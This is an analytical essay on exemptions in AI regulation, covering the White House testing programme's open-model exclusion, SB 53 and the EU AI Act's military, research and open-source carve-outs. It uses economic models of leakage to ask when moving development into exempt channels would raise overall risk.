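# Exemptions in AI rules and where AI development moves because of them

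## What exemptions are and what would count as migration

In early August 2026 the White House briefed AI companies on a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the programme covers closed models, which the public can use only through a service that the developer controls, and excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. In principle, a developer could avoid the tests by releasing its model openly.

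That exclusion is an exemption, which is a provision or limit of scope that frees some actors, uses, products or stages of work from a rule that binds otherwise similar ones. Work that falls under the rule is covered, and the rest is exempt. Most rules on advanced AI contain exemptions, and legislators usually have decent reasons for them. But exemptions may also cause migration, meaning that work that would have been covered is done in an exempt channel because of the rule. If that channel has less oversight, a law meant to reduce risk may move some of it to where it is harder to see.

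People more often assert than demonstrate that AI development moves into exempt channels. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a theoretical paper on AI governance, describes the movement of risk "from regulated to unregulated domains" as a predictable failure of rules that target particular applications or technical features. That may be true, but a developer must be able to get into the exempt channel and prefer being there, and both depend a good deal on the kind of exemption.

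### What exemptions turn on

Some exemptions depend on who does the work. A law can exempt small firms or universities, or a company by name. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, puts its heaviest duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The law also exempts anyone whose models take fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train, a measure called training compute. The count includes fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into two runs. The largest training runs probably crossed the threshold in 2025, according to the blog Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A threshold that high exempts nearly every existing model, at least until ordinary training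 runs reach it.

Other exemptions depend on what the system is for, commonly defence or research. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) points out that this wording does not clearly exclude commercial research. Because purpose depends on the developer's intentions, such exemptions are easy to claim and hard for regulators to check.

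A rule can also apply only to certain stages of work. If duties begin when a company releases a model, then everything before release is exempt, including internal deployment, which is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it. A developer can stay exempt by delaying release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do cover some of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that both laws require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use and send regulators confidential summaries every quarter.

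Exemptions can also depend on how a model is released. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that, in the words of *Beyond the Binary* (2026), "define a model's behaviour". A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. "Open source" is a narrower term. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reserves it for models under a licence that lets people use, study, modify and share them for any purpose, and notes continuing disagreement about whether the code and training data must also be public. An open-weight model can therefore miss an exemption written for open-source software. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall the copies once others have downloaded them.

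Some rules vary by place, most clearly in export control. An export licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to send a controlled item abroad. Whether an exporter needs one often depends on the destination, so the same chip may require a licence for one country but not another. BIS distinguishes a licence from a "License Exception", which is a standing authorisation to export an item that would otherwise require a licence, provided stated conditions are met.

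The published-information exclusion goes further than any such exception. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the US government's online copy of the rule, unclassified technology and software fall outside the export regulations once someone has published them without restricting their further distribution. Posting them on an open website is enough, as is handing them out at a public conference or sending a manuscript to a journal with the intention that it will be published. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information*, a guide to the rules, says qualifying fundamental research may also count. A company may therefore need a licence to send software to one foreign customer but not to release the same software to the whole world. US officials have been willing to withdraw the exclusion from particular items, so some encryption software stays under control after publication, as do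 files that a 3D printer or machine tool can turn directly into a gun.

### Migration and three things that resemble it

If there is a lot of activity in a rule's gap, migration would explain it. Yew and colleagues write, for example, that when the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to make crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. The producers changed what they did, and the rule gave them a reason to. But some of those crops would have existed anyway, because breeders had been irradiating seeds for decades before the EU had any such rules.

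Growth that would have happened anyway is probably the easiest thing to mistake for migration. For example, a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models, nine months before the White House gave them any exemption. The same administration was also promoting them. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wanted American open-source AI used around the world. The consultancy SmarterX observed that Meta released an open-weight model within days of the August briefings. Meta must have trained that model well beforehand, so the briefings could at most have affected the decision to publish it, and the timing alone is not evidence that they did.

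Relabelling is a further case, in which the activity stays the same and only its description changes to fit an exemption. Yew and colleagues cite Japan's use of a scientific exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year for "research". They class this as avoision, which means keeping to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Relabelling can do as much damage as migration, because the regulator can no longer see the work in either case. But it distorts the leakage rate, which is the rise in exempt activity divided by the fall in covered activity that a rule causes. Pure relabelling produces a rate of 100%, although nobody has done anything new. A tighter definition may be enough to fix relabelling, whereas real migration might require extending the rule to a new kind of work.

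Some loopholes go unused. Yew and colleagues list many ways around the EU AI Act but say there is so far "little documentation of avoision in the wild". The Act was new when they wrote, so the lack of evidence proves little. Still, a company might leave a loophole alone because it would lose more than it saved by using it. Yew and colleagues report estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. Saving that much could tempt a small firm, but a leading developer would hardly give away the weights of its main product to do so.

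### What it takes to show harm

Anyone who claims that an exemption has done harm through migration needs three facts:

1. **The activity moved.** Covered work fell and exempt work of the same kind rose. A large number of exempt projects does not establish this.
2. **The rule caused the move.** Without the rule, the work would have stayed where it was.
3. **The new channel has less oversight or more risk.** If it is equally well supervised and no more dangerous, the move is harmless.

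It is hard to establish that an exemption causes migration, even for the White House tests, where the exemption is very clear. The programme is voluntary, so a company that dislikes it can decline to take part. It is also unclear whether the exemption attracts business or drives it away. Fortune (2026) reported the view that exempt companies would face fewer obstacles, but also the fear that customers would drift towards "government-approved" closed models. In the second case, the exemption would push business towards the models the programme covers.

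Releasing a model's weights makes its use harder to supervise but makes the model itself easier to scrutinise. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models. They accept that once the weights are out, the developer cannot monitor use, spot abuse or trace misuse to a source, and users can remove the safeguards. They also argue that outside researchers can examine an open model much more closely than a closed one. Supervision of use seems to matter more for limiting misuse. However, Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models take so much computing power and skill to run and adapt that the danger lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

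A critic who establishes all three facts has still not shown that the rule made things worse overall. For that, exempt projects must be riskier than projects were before the rule, and enough projects must move. Suppose, for illustration, that every project carries one unit of risk before the rule, and that the rule halves this for projects that stay covered. If exempt projects carry two units and a share *m* of the projects moves, average risk becomes 0.5(1 − *m*) + 2*m*, which exceeds the original one unit only when *m* is greater than a third. If exempt projects still carry one unit, migration reduces the benefit of the rule but cannot raise average risk above its original level.

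### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Kind of evidence | Activity moved | The rule caused it | Less oversight or more risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal texts | No | No, though they can reveal a motive | Yes, as regards duties on paper |
| Economic models | No | Only under the model's assumptions | Only as an assumption |
| Statistical comparisons | Yes, given records of both channels | Often the best evidence there is | Sometimes, given data on harm |
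| Histories | Yes, for the case in question | Sometimes, from participants' own accounts | Often, with hindsight |
| Observation of AI developers | In part | Rarely | In part |

Statistical studies give the strongest evidence of cause because they include a comparison. A difference-in-differences study compares how an affected group and an unaffected group changed after a rule took effect, assuming that both would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Migration can distort this comparison. If ten projects move from the covered group to the exempt group, the difference between the groups changes by twenty while the total stays the same. Other researchers look for bunching, an unusually large number of firms or products just below a regulatory threshold. Bunching is good evidence that people respond to the threshold, but it does not by itself show whether a firm stayed small or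 only reported that it did. Most of the available statistics come from industries other than AI, and applying them to AI requires further argument.

Histories can offer better evidence of motive, since letters, testimony and memoirs sometimes record why people moved their work. But historians seldom write about loopholes that everybody ignored, so histories overrepresent the ones that mattered.

Watching AI developers directly is difficult. Companies do much of the relevant work in private, and the rules may be secret. The White House did not publish its testing framework, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents about it to a nonprofit that had sued for them. Exemptions may also end too soon for developers to reorganise their work around them. By 13 August, little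 more than a week after the briefings, the White House was reportedly preparing to include open-weight models in the tests after all, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in* (2026).

### Using an exemption and leaving the country

Companies also warn that strict rules will send AI development abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI, which has an interest in light rules, as saying that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive the work to jurisdictions with minimal oversight. This claim is about competition between governments. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) argues that governments and companies have to trade the risk of such arbitrage against the risk of fragmented rules, and may try to harmonise rules within clubs of like-minded countries. An exemption inside a rule is simpler to deal with, because whoever wrote it can narrow it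 without asking a foreign government.

The boundary between exemptions and migration is sometimes blurred. The EU AI Act applies to foreign providers if people use their systems' output in the EU, so a company that moves its head office abroad would also have to give up European customers to escape the Act. Yew and colleagues describe a partial move, in which a company keeps selling to Europeans but moves only the training of its models out of the EU, where it is unclear whether European copyright law still applies. This belongs with exemptions because the company is using a limit in the rule's scope.

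The American tests were never able to reach some other developers, because they depend on companies that want the US government's goodwill. Some of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the consultant Joseph Hoefer said, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." Ending the exemption for open weights would let the government ask Meta to submit its next open model, but it would change nothing for Moonshot.

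## What the EU AI Act leaves outside its scope

The EU AI Act's exemptions have been harder to change than the White House's exemption for open models, which the administration was reportedly ready to narrow within days. Legislators wrote the EU exemptions into the original 2024 text and left the main ones unchanged when they revised the Act in July 2026.

The exemptions are hard to understand without a few definitions. A provider is a person or organisation that builds an AI system, or has someone else build it, and then, under its own name, either places the system on the market or puts it into service. Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Putting it into service means supplying it to a user for first use, or starting to use it oneself. A deployer is anyone who uses the system in a professional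 capacity. Providers carry most of the duties, especially for high-risk systems, which include many tools for recruitment, education and biometric identification. Article 5 bans a few practices, and a separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks.

Five provisions of the Act create most of its exemptions. Four are in Article 2, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces as amended to 27 July 2026. The fifth is Article 53(2), which Yew and colleagues quote.

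| Provision | What it exempts | Limiting words | What ends the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(3) | Military, defence and national security systems | "exclusively" | Civilian or police use |
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models for scientific research | "sole purpose" | Any other purpose, and perhaps publication |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development | "prior to" market entry or service | Market entry, first use or real-world testing |
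| Article 2(12) | Systems under free and open-source licences | "unless" | High-risk or banned uses, or transparency duties under Article 50 |
| Article 53(2) | Open-source general-purpose models, from some duties only | Weights, architecture and usage information "made publicly available" | Systemic risk |

### Military work and national security

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. "Exclusively" is less strict than it sounds because it applies to each use separately, so the same software can be exempt at a barracks and covered at an airport. The exemption depends on the purpose, whoever the user is. A private contractor doing defence work is exempt, while an army that uses the same tool for flood relief probably isn't.

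Recital 24 covers systems that move between military and non-military use. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They guide its interpretation but aren't binding.) If an army takes over a system that a company sold for civilian or police use, the army's use is exempt, with or without modification, according to the recital's closing sentence in DATUREX's copy. If somebody uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies and that user has to make sure the system complies. A company that sells one system for both military and non-military purposes has to comply from the start.

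National security is the hardest of the three purposes to define. The Act defines law enforcement, which includes preventing threats to public security, but it does not define national security. A police unit watching a suspected terrorist cell could plausibly describe its work as either, and would avoid the Act's duties by calling it national security.

The military exemption is also worded more narrowly than the research exemptions. Article 2(3) exempts "AI systems", while Articles 2(6) and 2(8) exempt both systems and models. A company that sells a general-purpose model commercially would therefore seem to keep its duties for that model even if a defence ministry is one of its customers.

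### Research

The exemption in Article 2(6) depends on the purpose of the work, while the one in Article 2(8) depends on its timing. Article 2(8) is usually more useful to a company because it covers commercial product development of any size until launch, without requiring a scientific purpose. Recital 25, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, explicitly extends this to "product-oriented research".

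Article 2(6) also exempts systems that are put into service, as long as research is their only purpose. A laboratory can therefore build a tool and use it in its experiments for years. It is less clear whether a company's everyday use of its own model could count as research, since such a model normally has other purposes too.

Other EU law, including data protection law, still applies during development. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. To test a high-risk system that way, a developer needs either a formal testing plan or a place in a regulatory sandbox, where authorities supervise experiments for a limited time.

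### Open-source systems and models

The EU AI Act exempts open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, involve a banned practice, or fall under Article 50, which covers such things as chatbots and deepfakes. The Act imposes almost nothing on systems outside these categories, whatever their licence, so a developer has little reason to make a system open-source merely to qualify. Yew and colleagues call the Act's open-source exemptions "generous", but this is hard to see for AI systems.

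Article 53(2) gives open-source providers a larger exemption. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model, but open-source providers don't have to do either. They must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) also lists Article 54(6), which exempts open-source providers outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it.

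None of this relief applies if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Providers of such models have to notify the European Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure. A leading developer that released its model openly would still have all its duties under the Act, which is almost the reverse of the White House's original programme.

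The Act's articles do not define a free and open-source licence. Under *Recital 102*, the licence should let people run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software, data and models. It can require them to credit the original provider and share their own versions on comparable terms. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* added more detail in July 2025, about two weeks before the duties for these models began. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a provider qualifies for the open-source exemption only if it doesn't monetise the model and makes the parameters, architecture and usage information public. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission's AI Office bases its enforcement on them.

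The ban on monetisation makes "open-washing" much less of a concern. Yew and colleagues, who published a month before the guidelines, use the term for a company claiming the exemption while withholding documentation or restricting access. A company that wants to charge for its model now can't claim the exemption. It could still profit indirectly from a free model, and Yew and colleagues suggest that outside programmers might improve its technology without pay or that the model might undercut its rivals. But companies were releasing open models for those reasons before the Act existed, so such a release would be poor evidence that development had moved because of the exemption.

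The guidelines may leave a larger gap after a model is released. CADE reports that someone who modifies a general-purpose model may become its provider, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing the safeguards from an open model uses far less, so the person who does it would probably not become a provider.

### What the 2026 revision changed

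The Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), which revised the Act, left Articles 2(3), 2(6), 2(8), 2(12) and 53(2) unchanged. Its changes to scope mostly concern AI inside physical products.

The largest exemption is for machinery. Article 2(2) already exempted products such as aircraft and cars, which have their own safety laws, from most of the Act, and the Omnibus moved machinery into the same group. The Commission must write matching requirements for AI into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, which is also when the Act's own requirements for high-risk products begin. The machinery rules are then meant to protect people as well as the Act would, and if they do, the exemption does no harm. A new Article 2(13) also lets the Commission exempt other products from particular duties where existing product law protects people at least as well.

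The Omnibus also narrowed the open-source exemption without changing its text. It added AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, to the practices banned by Article 5. Article 2(12) doesn't exempt banned systems, so the ban also covers those released under an open licence. It applies from 2 December 2026. A provider whose system was not built to make such material breaks the rule only if the material is a foreseeable result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

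Some exemptions depend on when a system reaches the market. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and biometrics by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged. According to the Omnibus's recitals, a single unit sold by the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. This rewards companies for launching early and then leaving the product unchanged, which may be attractive for machines with a fixed design. Most AI developers update their software constantly, so freezing a design could easily cost them more than complying.

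### Avoision, and researchers caught by accident

Yew and colleagues sort the possible ways around the Act into three tiers, according to how much of it a company escapes. In the first tier, scope, the company arranges its work so that the Act doesn't apply at all. For example, it might run its AI abroad and have a person there read the output and make the decision that affects somebody in the EU. In the second, exemptions, it arranges its work to qualify for the research or open-source exemptions. In the third, categories, it accepts that the Act applies but tries to qualify for lighter duties, perhaps by presenting an educational tool as a general-purpose model for which education is only one use.

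They include a tactic only if it meets three criteria:

1. It complies with the letter of the law.
2. It runs contrary to the law's intent.
3. It is economically rational, meaning that it offers some tangible benefit over compliance, such as lower costs.

Companies plausibly have a financial motive to seek a lawful exemption. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that compliance could add as much as 17% to development costs, and fines for breaking the Act run up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. But the third criterion covers only a tactic's benefits, not what the company might lose by using it, such as customers who want a compliant product.

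The first criterion is also uncertain, because nobody knows what complies with the letter of the Act until courts have interpreted it. Some of the precedents in the paper went badly for the companies involved. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric privacy did not apply because the relevant processing took place on remote servers, but a court refused to dismiss the case. Several defendants in American patent cases claimed an exemption for experimental use while pursuing revenue, and lost. Yew and colleagues accept that courts may make some of the tactics they describe implausible. They also acknowledge that they found little documented avoision of the Act itself, though their taxonomy is useful for deciding where to look for it.

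In *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, Wernick and Meding (2025), of the University of Tübingen, argue that the Act applies to genuine researchers who think they are exempt. Their concern is nearly the opposite of that of Yew and colleagues, who fear that companies will pass off commercial work as research.

One argument is that publishing a research system could bring it under the Act. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and put into service for research, but it does not mention placing them on the market. Computer scientists routinely upload their code and models to public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and major conferences encourage them to. Supply can count as commercial even when it is free, so an upload might place a system on the market, end the protection of Article 2(8) and make the researcher a provider. If the system is high-risk, the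 researcher would then have to manage its risks throughout its life, document its data and design, and meet standards for accuracy and security, even if it was released under an open-source licence.

Wernick and Meding consider three replies: that EU law protects the freedom of science, that academic publishing isn't commercial, and that the Act regulates products and science doesn't make products. The second reply seems strongest to me.

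Under the EU's guide to its product rules, whether an activity is commercial is decided case by case, based on how regular the supply is and what the supplier intends. Occasional supply by charities or hobbyists does not normally count. Wernick and Meding answer that the Act exempts only non-professional use, which suggests that professional work in general counts as commercial. But that exemption concerns people who use AI systems, so it is weak evidence of whether a university that gives one away is acting commercially.

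The research exemption in Article 2(6) covers the whole Regulation and makes no exception for the practices banned by Article 5, whereas Article 2(12) does. The text therefore contradicts the claim that the research exemption excludes those practices and that even in-house experiments on a banned system could bring liability.

The EU AI Act's research exemption creates an awkward incentive not to publish. A laboratory that keeps a high-risk system to itself and uses it only for research is clearly exempt, but one that publishes the same system for others to examine may not be. If researchers respond by publishing less, the exemption will have made their work less visible, even if no company exploits it.

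Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish models rather than complete systems, and to limit the models' use to research. But a licence that allows only research would probably not count as free and open-source, so a researcher who released a general-purpose model under one could lose the exemption in Article 53(2).

### From a university lab to a police force

Suppose that in 2028, once the high-risk rules for biometrics apply, a university laboratory trains a vision model to recognise people by their faces in camera footage and publishes the model openly. A company builds it into a surveillance system and sells the system to a defence ministry, which later lends it to a police force.

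While the model stays in the laboratory, the university has no duties under the Act, because Articles 2(6) and 2(8) both exempt the work. Data protection law still governs the photographs of faces. If the researchers test the model on passers-by at a railway station, they are testing in real-world conditions and can no longer rely on Article 2(8).

The university's position is less certain once it publishes its face-recognition model. The model is almost certainly not general-purpose, so Article 53 doesn't apply. The European Commission reserves that label for models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or produce images or video from text, and this one only recognises faces. If the university releases only the weights, it probably has no provider duties either, because the high-risk rules apply to systems, not to models alone. If it adds a website where visitors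 can upload footage and identify people, it has arguably released a high-risk system, and would owe the full set of duties if the release counts as commercial.

Article 2(3) exempts both the company's sale to the ministry and the ministry's own use, so long as the purpose is exclusively military. If the company offers the same system to airports, it has to comply as a provider. It would normally need a written agreement with its suppliers to get the information that compliance requires. The university doesn't have to enter into one, because Article 25(4) exempts those who publish components, other than general-purpose models, under an open-source licence.

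Lending an exempt military, defence or national security system to the police brings it under the Act, even if the loan lasts only a week. Under recital 24, the police force has to make sure that the system complies. The force may also become the provider, since the Act gives that role to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. It would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets the requirements. As a deployer, it must also arrange human oversight, keep logs and assess the effect on fundamental rights. It can't use the system for live face recognition in public places, outside narrow exceptions in Article 5.

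The duties apply again once the police are involved, but the police would struggle to meet many of them because they did not train the model. The information they need may be spread among people with no obligation to share it. Article 25(2) requires a system's initial provider to give a new provider the necessary information and technical access, and the Omnibus spelled out what that includes. But the company made an exempt sale, so it was arguably never a provider under the Act, and the university is exempt as an open-source supplier.

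A police force can also seek an exemption by describing its surveillance as national security work. If that description holds, the Act does not apply to the system.

### What start-ups said they would do

The best-known figures on how companies might respond to the Act come from appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), which covered 113 AI start-ups based in the EU and 15 venture capital investors. Half of the start-ups believed the Act would slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering "stopping to develop AI or relocation outside the EU" (quoted from the full report, Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey Report*, 2022).

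That 16% is about 18 companies, and it combines start-ups considering leaving with those considering giving up on AI, which would not be migration. The figure is also a little uncertain, as ActuIA, a trade publication, put it at about 12% and counted seven investment funds instead of 15. The start-ups were reacting to a draft, more than a year before legislators settled the final exemptions. They also had an interest in lighter rules, and telling a survey that they were thinking of leaving did not commit them to doing so.

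Start-ups leave Europe for other reasons too. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2025) cites an estimate that about 10% of the EU's scale-ups, or fast-growing young companies, relocate abroad, about 85% of them to the United States. Many of those considering the move expect better access to markets and investment. A study that only counted departures after the Act would include many companies that would have left anyway. Relocating also would not, by itself, free a company from the Act.

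Between 33% and 50% of the surveyed start-ups' systems would count as high-risk, according to appliedAI, compared with the 5–15% the Commission had assumed. If the start-ups judged their own products correctly, far more companies than the Commission expected have a reason to look for a lighter category. The survey and the legal text can show that companies have a reason and a way to do this, but not whether any did. The high-risk duties that most of these companies would have reason to avoid do not begin until December 2027, so changes in behaviour should show up sooner among developers of general-purpose models, whose duties began in August 2025.

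## Economic models of rules that bind only some actors

Until the EU AI Act's high-risk duties begin, nobody can count the companies that moved to avoid them. Economic models can show under what conditions such moves would cause harm, but not whether companies will move. Economists worked out much of this for pollution, because a carbon price often applies to some factories but not to their competitors.

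### How a partial rule shifts activity

Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each can make a unit for €10, and the market price starts at €100 and falls by €1 for every unit they sell between them. If each firm chooses the most profitable quantity given what the other produces, which economists call Cournot competition, each sells 30 units at €40. Now suppose a rule adds €15 to the cost of every unit at one firm and exempts the other.

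1. The covered firm's costs rise to €25 a unit, so it cuts its output from 30 units to 20.
2. The smaller supply pushes the price up to €45, so the exempt firm expands from 30 units to 35.
3. The exempt firm now earns €35 on each unit and the covered firm only €20, so anyone building new capacity would rather build it at the exempt firm.

These changes give the leakage rate:

leakage rate = (increase in exempt activity) / (decrease in covered activity) = 5 / 10 = 50%

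Total output still falls, from 60 units to 55. If the market has more firms and the rule adds the same cost per unit at each covered firm, the leakage rate in this model is *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of exempt firms. The rate is 75% with three exempt firms and 90% with nine, however many firms the rule covers. This assumes that exempt firms make an equally good product and can expand at will. Few exempt AI developers could expand quickly at the frontier, because they would need scarce chips and staff.

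### When migration makes a rule backfire

Whether a high leakage rate makes things worse depends on how risky the activity is in each channel. The earlier example, in which average risk rose once more than a third of projects had moved, is one case of a general condition. Let *r*₀ be the risk per unit of activity before the rule, *r*c the risk under oversight and *r*u the risk in the exempt channel. If total activity stays the same and a share *m* of it migrates, risk per unit after the rule is (1 − *m*)*r*c + *m* *r*u. As long as oversight lowers risk and the exempt channel is riskier than the covered one, the rule reduces total risk when

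*m* < (*r*₀ − *r*c) / (*r*u − *r*c)

With *r*₀ = 1, *r*c = 0.6 and *r*u = 1.5, the break-even share is 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. The table gives the break-even share for other values of *r*c and *r*u, always with *r*₀ = 1.

| Risk under oversight | Exempt risk 1.0 | Exempt risk 1.2 | Exempt risk 1.5 | Exempt risk 2.0 | Exempt risk 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (strong rule) | 100% | 78% | 58% | 41% | 26% |
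| 0.6 | 100% | 67% | 44% | 29% | 17% |
| 0.8 (weak rule) | 100% | 50% | 29% | 17% | 9% |

If exempt work is no riskier than the work was before the rule, the break-even share is 100%. Migration can therefore make a rule backfire only if exempt work is riskier than the original activity or if total activity grows.

Growth in exempt activity can cancel a rule's reduction in total risk even if exempt activity is no riskier per unit than before. If *r*u = *r*₀ = 1, *r*c = 0.6 and half the activity migrates, total risk falls to 0.8, but new exempt activity equal to a fifth of the original total would bring it back to 1. A rule that only raises costs tends to shrink total activity, as in the two-firm example, so the growth would need some other cause. For example, a developer might release its model's weights to qualify for an exemption, and thousands of people who could not have built such a model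 might then adapt it.

Some covered activity may also stop altogether, which makes a rule less likely to backfire. With *r*u = 1.5, a leakage rate of 50% could never raise total risk above its original level. Even if all covered activity disappeared, the exempt activity replacing it would carry only 0.75 units of risk.

Of these quantities, *r*u is probably the hardest to measure. The riskiest projects often have the most to gain from escaping oversight, so the exempt channel may look dangerous only because dangerous projects moved there. If a project carries 1.5 units of risk both before and after it moves, the move has added no risk. A fair test tracks the risk of the same projects as they move from one channel to the other.

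### A carbon price that stops at the state border

In *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, Fowlie (2009) applied a larger version of the two-firm model to California's electricity market. The state wanted to limit carbon dioxide from power stations but had no legal authority over stations in neighbouring states that sell to the same customers.

Fowlie's 2007 working paper describes the model's calibration, which used hourly demand for 2004 and the ownership, fuel costs, capacity and emissions of individual generating units in California and six nearby states. In the model, eleven large firms chose their output strategically, and smaller ones took the price as given. Fowlie then simulated every hour of the year with no carbon price, with a carbon price on all producers, and with a carbon price on California producers only. Without a carbon price,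 the simulated average electricity price was within about 2% of the real one, but simulated emissions from the plants supplying California were 4–5% too high.

Exempting the out-of-state producers left about a third of the reductions that full coverage would have achieved, at more than twice the cost per ton, according to Fowlie's 2008 version. The working paper's figures for a carbon price of $25 a ton, in the simpler of its two strategic models, show why:

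| | No rule | All producers covered | Only California covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions from California's plants (million tons) | 53.7 | 57.7 | 35.8 |
| Emissions from all seven states (million tons) | 227.5 | 206.3 | 220.7 |
| Cost per ton avoided | – | $27.95 | $77.90 |

Under full coverage, California's own plants would have emitted more than before, presumably because they were cleaner than the coal plants in neighboring states and took over some of their production. The partial rule instead shifted production out of California. The leakage rate was 62%, and it reached as much as 75% across the strategic models and carbon prices. When Fowlie assumed that no firm could influence prices, leakage was roughly 100%.

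In this model, a partial rule can raise emissions above their original level, but only if the exempt producers are dirtier. With one covered and one exempt firm, the exempt firm has to be more than twice as dirty as the covered one. If the covered firms are dirtier, a partial rule can cut emissions more than a full one, because production shifts towards cleaner plants. An exemption for small AI developers might likewise reduce risk more than a full rule would, if their models are less dangerous.

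Fowlie held emissions per unit of output fixed, so the power stations in the model could cut emissions only by producing less. Most AI rules instead call for developers to do the same work more safely, which leaves more room for a partial rule to help. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation*, which derives simple leakage formulas for single industries, similarly gives an illustrative leakage estimate for European steel of 25–30% or much higher, unless regulated firms become more efficient.

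Power from one plant is also unusually easy to replace with power from another, since customers can't tell them apart. Even in electricity markets, real behaviour may not match the model. IEMAC (2022), a committee that advises California on its carbon market, noted that the state's gas plants cut output mainly in daylight while coal plants elsewhere in the West ran more in the evening, which is hard to explain as one replacing the other.

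### Rules that bind only the downstream firm

A partial rule can also backfire without any activity migrating. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled two firms that build a product in turn: a generalist, which makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it to a particular use. The game runs in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms.
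2. The firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist pays to bring the model up to some level of safety, or abstains.
4. The specialist pays to raise it further, or abstains.
5. They share the revenue, which in the simplest version rises in proportion to the product's final safety.

In Laufer and colleagues' model, each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. They set the cost and revenue parameters to 1, and without regulation the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. If the two firms split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

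Suppose the regulator requires only the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The generalist can stop investing in safety, because the specialist will have to make up the difference. If the split stays equal, the generalist's profit rises to 0.245 and the specialist's falls to about 0.005, just enough to keep it in business. The product's safety level is then 0.49, slightly lower than without the rule.

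That loss is tiny, but a weaker floor does more damage. On the same assumptions, the generalist gains by investing nothing if the floor is between 0.375 and 0.5, and the product then only just meets the floor. A floor of 0.38 would therefore cut safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the generalist does better by investing as before, so the rule has no effect.

The rule can't backfire if the floor is at or above the level the firms would have reached anyway. Covering both firms can work better. With floors of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they would without regulation, because each was willing to invest more if the other did too, and the rule guarantees that both do.

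In the break-even condition, *r*c rises above *r*₀ because the weak floor makes the covered product itself riskier. The EU AI Act is structured somewhat similarly below its systemic-risk threshold, since its safety standards bind the companies that build high-risk systems but not the providers of the general-purpose models those systems are built on.

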